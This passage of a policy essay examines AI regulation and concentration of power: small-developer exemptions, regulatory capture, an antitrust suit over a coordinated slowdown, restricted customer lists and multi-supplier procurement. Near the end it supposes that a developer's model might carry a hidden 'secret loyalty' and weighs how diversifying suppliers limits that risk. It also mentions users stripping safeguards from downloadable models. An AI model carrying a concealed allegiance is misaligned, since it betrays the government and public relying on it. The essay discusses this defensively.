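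Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a new model is used to help build the next one. This could reduce concentration among developers rather than increase it, because it would mostly constrain whoever has just made a large advance and would give followers time to catch up.

### Exemptions for small developers

The usual way to deal with fixed compliance costs is to exempt small companies. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. A company with $500 million in revenue could presumably bear a $5 million compliance bill, which is 1 per cent of that revenue.

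A compute threshold on its own would exempt far fewer companies. In October, Sacks objected that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) repeats the warning. He has a point about a threshold of 10^25 operations. An H100 running at 40 per cent of full speed would need about 7 million hours to perform that many, which would cost $14 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Many start-ups can raise that much, so it is mainly the revenue or spending test that protects small companies.

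Sacks's other example is the large number of small custom models that businesses make for their own use. The objection is weaker here because adapting an existing model normally takes little compute, and a law can explicitly exempt the adapter from responsibility for the original training run. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally counts as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

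Exemptions also have drawbacks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. Companies may also stay small on purpose to remain exempt. American accounting reforms exempted listed companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from some audit requirements. Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found that the exempt companies then invested less and paid more cash to shareholders, apparently to stay below the threshold. Introducing the duties gradually would weaken that incentive.

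Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe has chosen strict liability, under rules that start on 9 December. Liability spares a harmless start-up the cost of an annual audit. But it is a poor deterrent against a catastrophe whose damages would exceed everything the company owns, and a small company reaches that limit sooner than a large one.

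### Incumbents as authors of the rules

Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture. The suspicion is natural when a company drafts the bill that would regulate it. Dave Karpf adds that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

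A company's commercial interest in a rule does not prove the rule wrong, and officials need developers' technical knowledge. A better test is whom each provision burdens. A mandatory wait before internal use would be expensive for Anthropic, while a rule letting developers choose and pay their evaluators would be convenient for it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for government power to block dangerous deployments but warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Congress would be wise not to let a company regulated by the law define what counts as overly broad.

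### The antitrust suit of September 2026

A private agreement among the leading AI companies could concentrate capability more directly than any licence, because each would know that the others were holding back. Four subscribers to AI services allege that such an agreement exists, and on 18 September they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users.

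Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the plaintiffs' theory. On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for slower development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs say this was an unlawful agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they also cite the employees' July letter as an earlier step. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation.

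If there was an agreement, a safety motive may not make it lawful. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that an engineers' society could not justify a ban on competitive bidding among its members by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. Proving an agreement will be harder. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint rests on the companies' public statements, and praising a rival's essay falls short of promising to train fewer models. The plaintiffs must also show harm, which may be difficult because VandeHei and Allen wrote eleven weeks after the essay that models were growing more powerful by the day.

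Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The companies have since approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubts that they are sincere in seeking more regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

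Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that shut out competitors. But most welcomed guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. The lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

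The Justice Department has given guidance quickly before. In 2020 it promised to answer companies cooperating on the pandemic within seven days, and within weeks it cleared a joint effort by medical distributors to supply protective equipment. A letter could similarly let developers share information about a dangerous flaw but forbid them to discuss prices or release dates. Subscribers could still sue, because the letter would state only what the department plans to do. The department and the FTC were already revising their general 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked experts in July what the new version should cover.

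### Who gets on the list

Restricting a model to trusted users deliberately limits its capabilities to fewer people. Anthropic chose a few dozen technology and security companies and the American government as the first partners for its strongest hacking model. In late June, Commerce Department officials briefly controlled who else could have Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

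An official who controls such a customer list can favour a company that supports the administration or leave out one that has criticised it. An excluded company can hardly prove favouritism if nobody has published the criteria. HSF Kramer describes a government that wants free use of the AI systems it buys while limiting what foreigners may use. Anthropic has been in court over its refusal to allow fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. If the government wins such disputes and also controls the customer list, a few officials will have the widest access and the fewest restrictions.

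Still, releasing some capabilities to everyone would be reckless. No public model had completed the National Cyber Security Centre's simulated attack by March 2026, but a full attempt cost about £65. At that price, a criminal group with a stronger model could make a thousand attempts for £65,000. If software makers on an access list receive such a model first, they can repair flaws before attackers can use it to look for them.

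The exclusive power that the list gives approved users depends largely on how long the restriction lasts. If a developer releases a new model every four months and limits each one to approved users for the first two, those users have a better model than everyone else half the time. If the restriction lasts four months, they always do. A fixed expiry date, with published reasons for any extension, would keep the precaution from becoming a permanent advantage for approved users.

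Lifting the restriction would not make access equal, either. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI makes it much easier to turn money into labour. A billionaire who wants a million human workers has to find, persuade and organise them, but needs only chips to run copies of a model.

### Designs that spread access

Governments and developers have tried several ways of limiting dangerous access without leaving it to a few people, though mostly in part.

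| Design | What it is meant to prevent | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Only a company's leaders know what its models can do | Under way at Anthropic |
| Early access for allied governments | Allies have to rely on Washington's word | Britain tests American models; the June order still cut off British customers |
| Equal access for legislatures and courts | The executive outmatches the bodies that oversee it | Proposed |
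| Several suppliers to the government | One company's hidden loyalty spreads through the state | Tried in part, in American defence contracts |
| Published criteria | Officials favour friends | In force in state and European laws, but absent from the American review before release |
| Antitrust guidance | Safety talks become a cartel, or fear of lawsuits stops them | Used in other industries; proposed for AI |

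Legislatures' lack of access is the largest gap. If a president's staff can draft a thousand legal arguments overnight with a model that Congress lacks, oversight becomes much harder. Forethought recommends building technical expertise inside the legislature as well as the executive. Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment for this kind of work but closed it in 1995. A new one would need the same models as the executive, enough compute to use them seriously, and records that the executive could not read. Judges reviewing a secret restriction on a model would need something similar, perhaps through a court-appointed expert. Each additional user makes a leak more likely, so these bodies should probably start with the less dangerous tools.

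LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes giving Congress a say over the government's own AI systems, loosely modelled on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. This is meant to replace some of the restraint that human soldiers and officials now provide. Congress could object to a system without passing a new law, which a president could veto. The check would be weak when the president's party controlled Congress, and an agency might split a large deployment into small ones to avoid a vote.

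Using several suppliers can also reduce the risk that a secret loyalty in one developer's model compromises all of a government's systems. Suppose each of three developers' models has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a secret loyalty. A government that buys everything from one developer runs a 5 per cent risk that all its systems are compromised. If it buys from all three, the risk that at least one supplier is compromised rises to 14 per cent, but the risk that at least two are falls to 0.7 per cent. This benefit depends on the developers being independent. If they train on one another's outputs or hire the same contractor to prepare their data, a single person might compromise them all.

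In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which made the military less dependent on any one company. Having these alternatives also made it easier for officials to push Anthropic aside in 2026, when the company refused some military uses. Having several suppliers can protect a government from a disloyal developer, but it protects the public from the government only if more than one supplier is willing to refuse.
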